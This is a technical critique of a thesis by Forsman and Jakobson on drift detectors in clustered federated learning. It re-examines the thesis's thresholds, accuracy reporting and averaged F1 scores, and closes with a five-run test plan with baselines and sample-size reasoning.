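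In the circle experiment, a point's label depends on whether it lies inside a circle that moves and changes size. Five of the nine detectors found no drifts at all, and two found one each. Forsman and Jakobson attribute this to the similarity of the concepts, but the settings probably contributed. FHDDM, for example, compares accuracy over the last 25 examples with its best earlier value. It raises an alarm if accuracy has fallen by

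√(ln(1/α) / (2 · 25)),

where α is the permitted error probability. With α = 0.001, as in this experiment, the required fall is 0.37. If the points are spread evenly, no drift relabels more than about a third of them, so the expected fall is too small. A window of 100 examples needs a fall of only 0.19, but it also gives the model more time to learn the new concept before the window fills.

Forsman and Jakobson note that accuracy stayed above 90% in this experiment even without a detector. However, they tested each group's model on every concept and reported the highest result, which can be much higher than the accuracy clients get. In the experiment with suddenly reversed labels, a single group without a detector at one point had nine clients with the first concept and six with the second. The reported accuracy of 82.4% was for the first concept. The same model would get only 17.6% right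 when every label is reversed, so its average accuracy over all 15 clients would be 56.5%.

Good drift detection didn't guarantee good grouping. With four concepts mixed, HDDM-A detected every drift, after an average of 18.5 examples. (The thesis's conclusion gives 11.7, which is the standard deviation in its results table.) But a client with the fourth concept joined another concept's group, and the fourth concept got its own group only 123 seconds into a run of about 180 seconds. MDDM-G raised 27 false alarms, but its groups matched the concepts almost perfectly. Forsman and Jakobson suggest that extra alarms give clients more chances to find the right group. The thesis reports variation between clients but not between repeated runs, so chance may also explain the difference.

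Averaging can distort detection scores as well. For EDDM on gradual drift, the thesis gives an average F1 score of 0.835, with an average precision of 0.533 and recall of 0.644. These three averages can't all cover the same clients, because a client's F1 is never higher than the average of its precision and recall. The F1 average presumably leaves out clients for which EDDM found no drift. F1 calculated from the total counts is 2 · 29 / (2 · 29 + 16 + 16) = 0.64.

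All nine detectors took less than 0.12 milliseconds per example and stored at most 100 past results. Training a new model after an alarm took HDDM-A clients an average of 2 to 8 milliseconds, depending on the experiment. DDM clients took 631 milliseconds in the circle experiment, because they had collected an average of 624 examples between warning and alarm. Forsman and Jakobson did not measure the time needed to score all the groups' models, which grows with the number of groups and could exceed the detection time.

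### A test plan

The following five runs test different parts of a system. Each should include the same four baselines: a single model trained on all data, one trained only on the newest time step, groups that stay fixed after the start, and the oracle. The last column lists an additional baseline specific to the problem each run tests.

| Run | How to create it | What to measure | Additional baseline |
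|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | Shuffle each client's examples across time steps | False alarms per client and time step, surplus groups, lost accuracy | The same system without its detector |
| Staggered real drift | Swap two labels at one more client in each time step | Missed drifts, delay, wrongly grouped pairs, recovery time | The same system with true drift times |
| Label shift | Resample each client's examples to change the class shares | Alarms, changes of group, accuracy for each class | Adaptive-FedAvg |
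| Two new concepts at once | In one time step, swap labels 1 and 2 at some clients and 3 and 4 at others | Pairs wrongly together or apart, largest number of models, data sent | FedDrift-Eager, which puts all newly drifted clients in one group |
| Recurring concept | Bring back the first concept after several time steps in which no client has it | Whether clients rejoin the old group, accuracy on return, recovery time | A new model trained from scratch |

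The run without drift comes first because it sets the thresholds, which should stay the same in the other four runs. Shuffling removes changes over time but keeps the differences between clients. The run should start with an untrained model so that it includes the period when loss falls quickly. Ten clients over 30 time steps provide 300 tests. If none raises an alarm and the tests are independent, the false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

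Showing that a detector rarely misses drifts also takes many trials. In the thesis's simplest experiment, all nine detectors found every one of the 15 drifts, but a detector that misses 18% of drifts would still find all 15 about one time in twenty. A detector has to find about 60 drifts without a miss to show that its miss rate is below 5%. Six staggered runs with ten clients each would provide 60 drifts and also show how much accuracy varies between runs. All methods should receive the same data in each run.

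Before testing label shift, the tester has to decide which response counts as correct. Fielding is designed to move a client whose class frequencies change, whereas FedDAA is designed to leave it in its group and keep its old data. The tester should therefore measure accuracy on both the new class mix and a balanced one, since a model can do well on the new mix while losing accuracy on classes that have become rare.

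In the recurring run, the old concept has to disappear from all clients for a while, because a group's model can change once none of its members has data from the group's concept. This happened in one of the thesis's runs with suddenly reversed labels. The last client in the first concept's group drifted but kept training the group's model until its detector noticed the change. When the first concept returned at another client, the old model no longer fitted well enough, so the client started a third group although there were only two concepts.

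A system for phones should also be tested on the staggered run with only a fifth of its clients available at a time. Accuracy and delay should be measured for the absent clients too, since they keep using a model while they wait to be regrouped.
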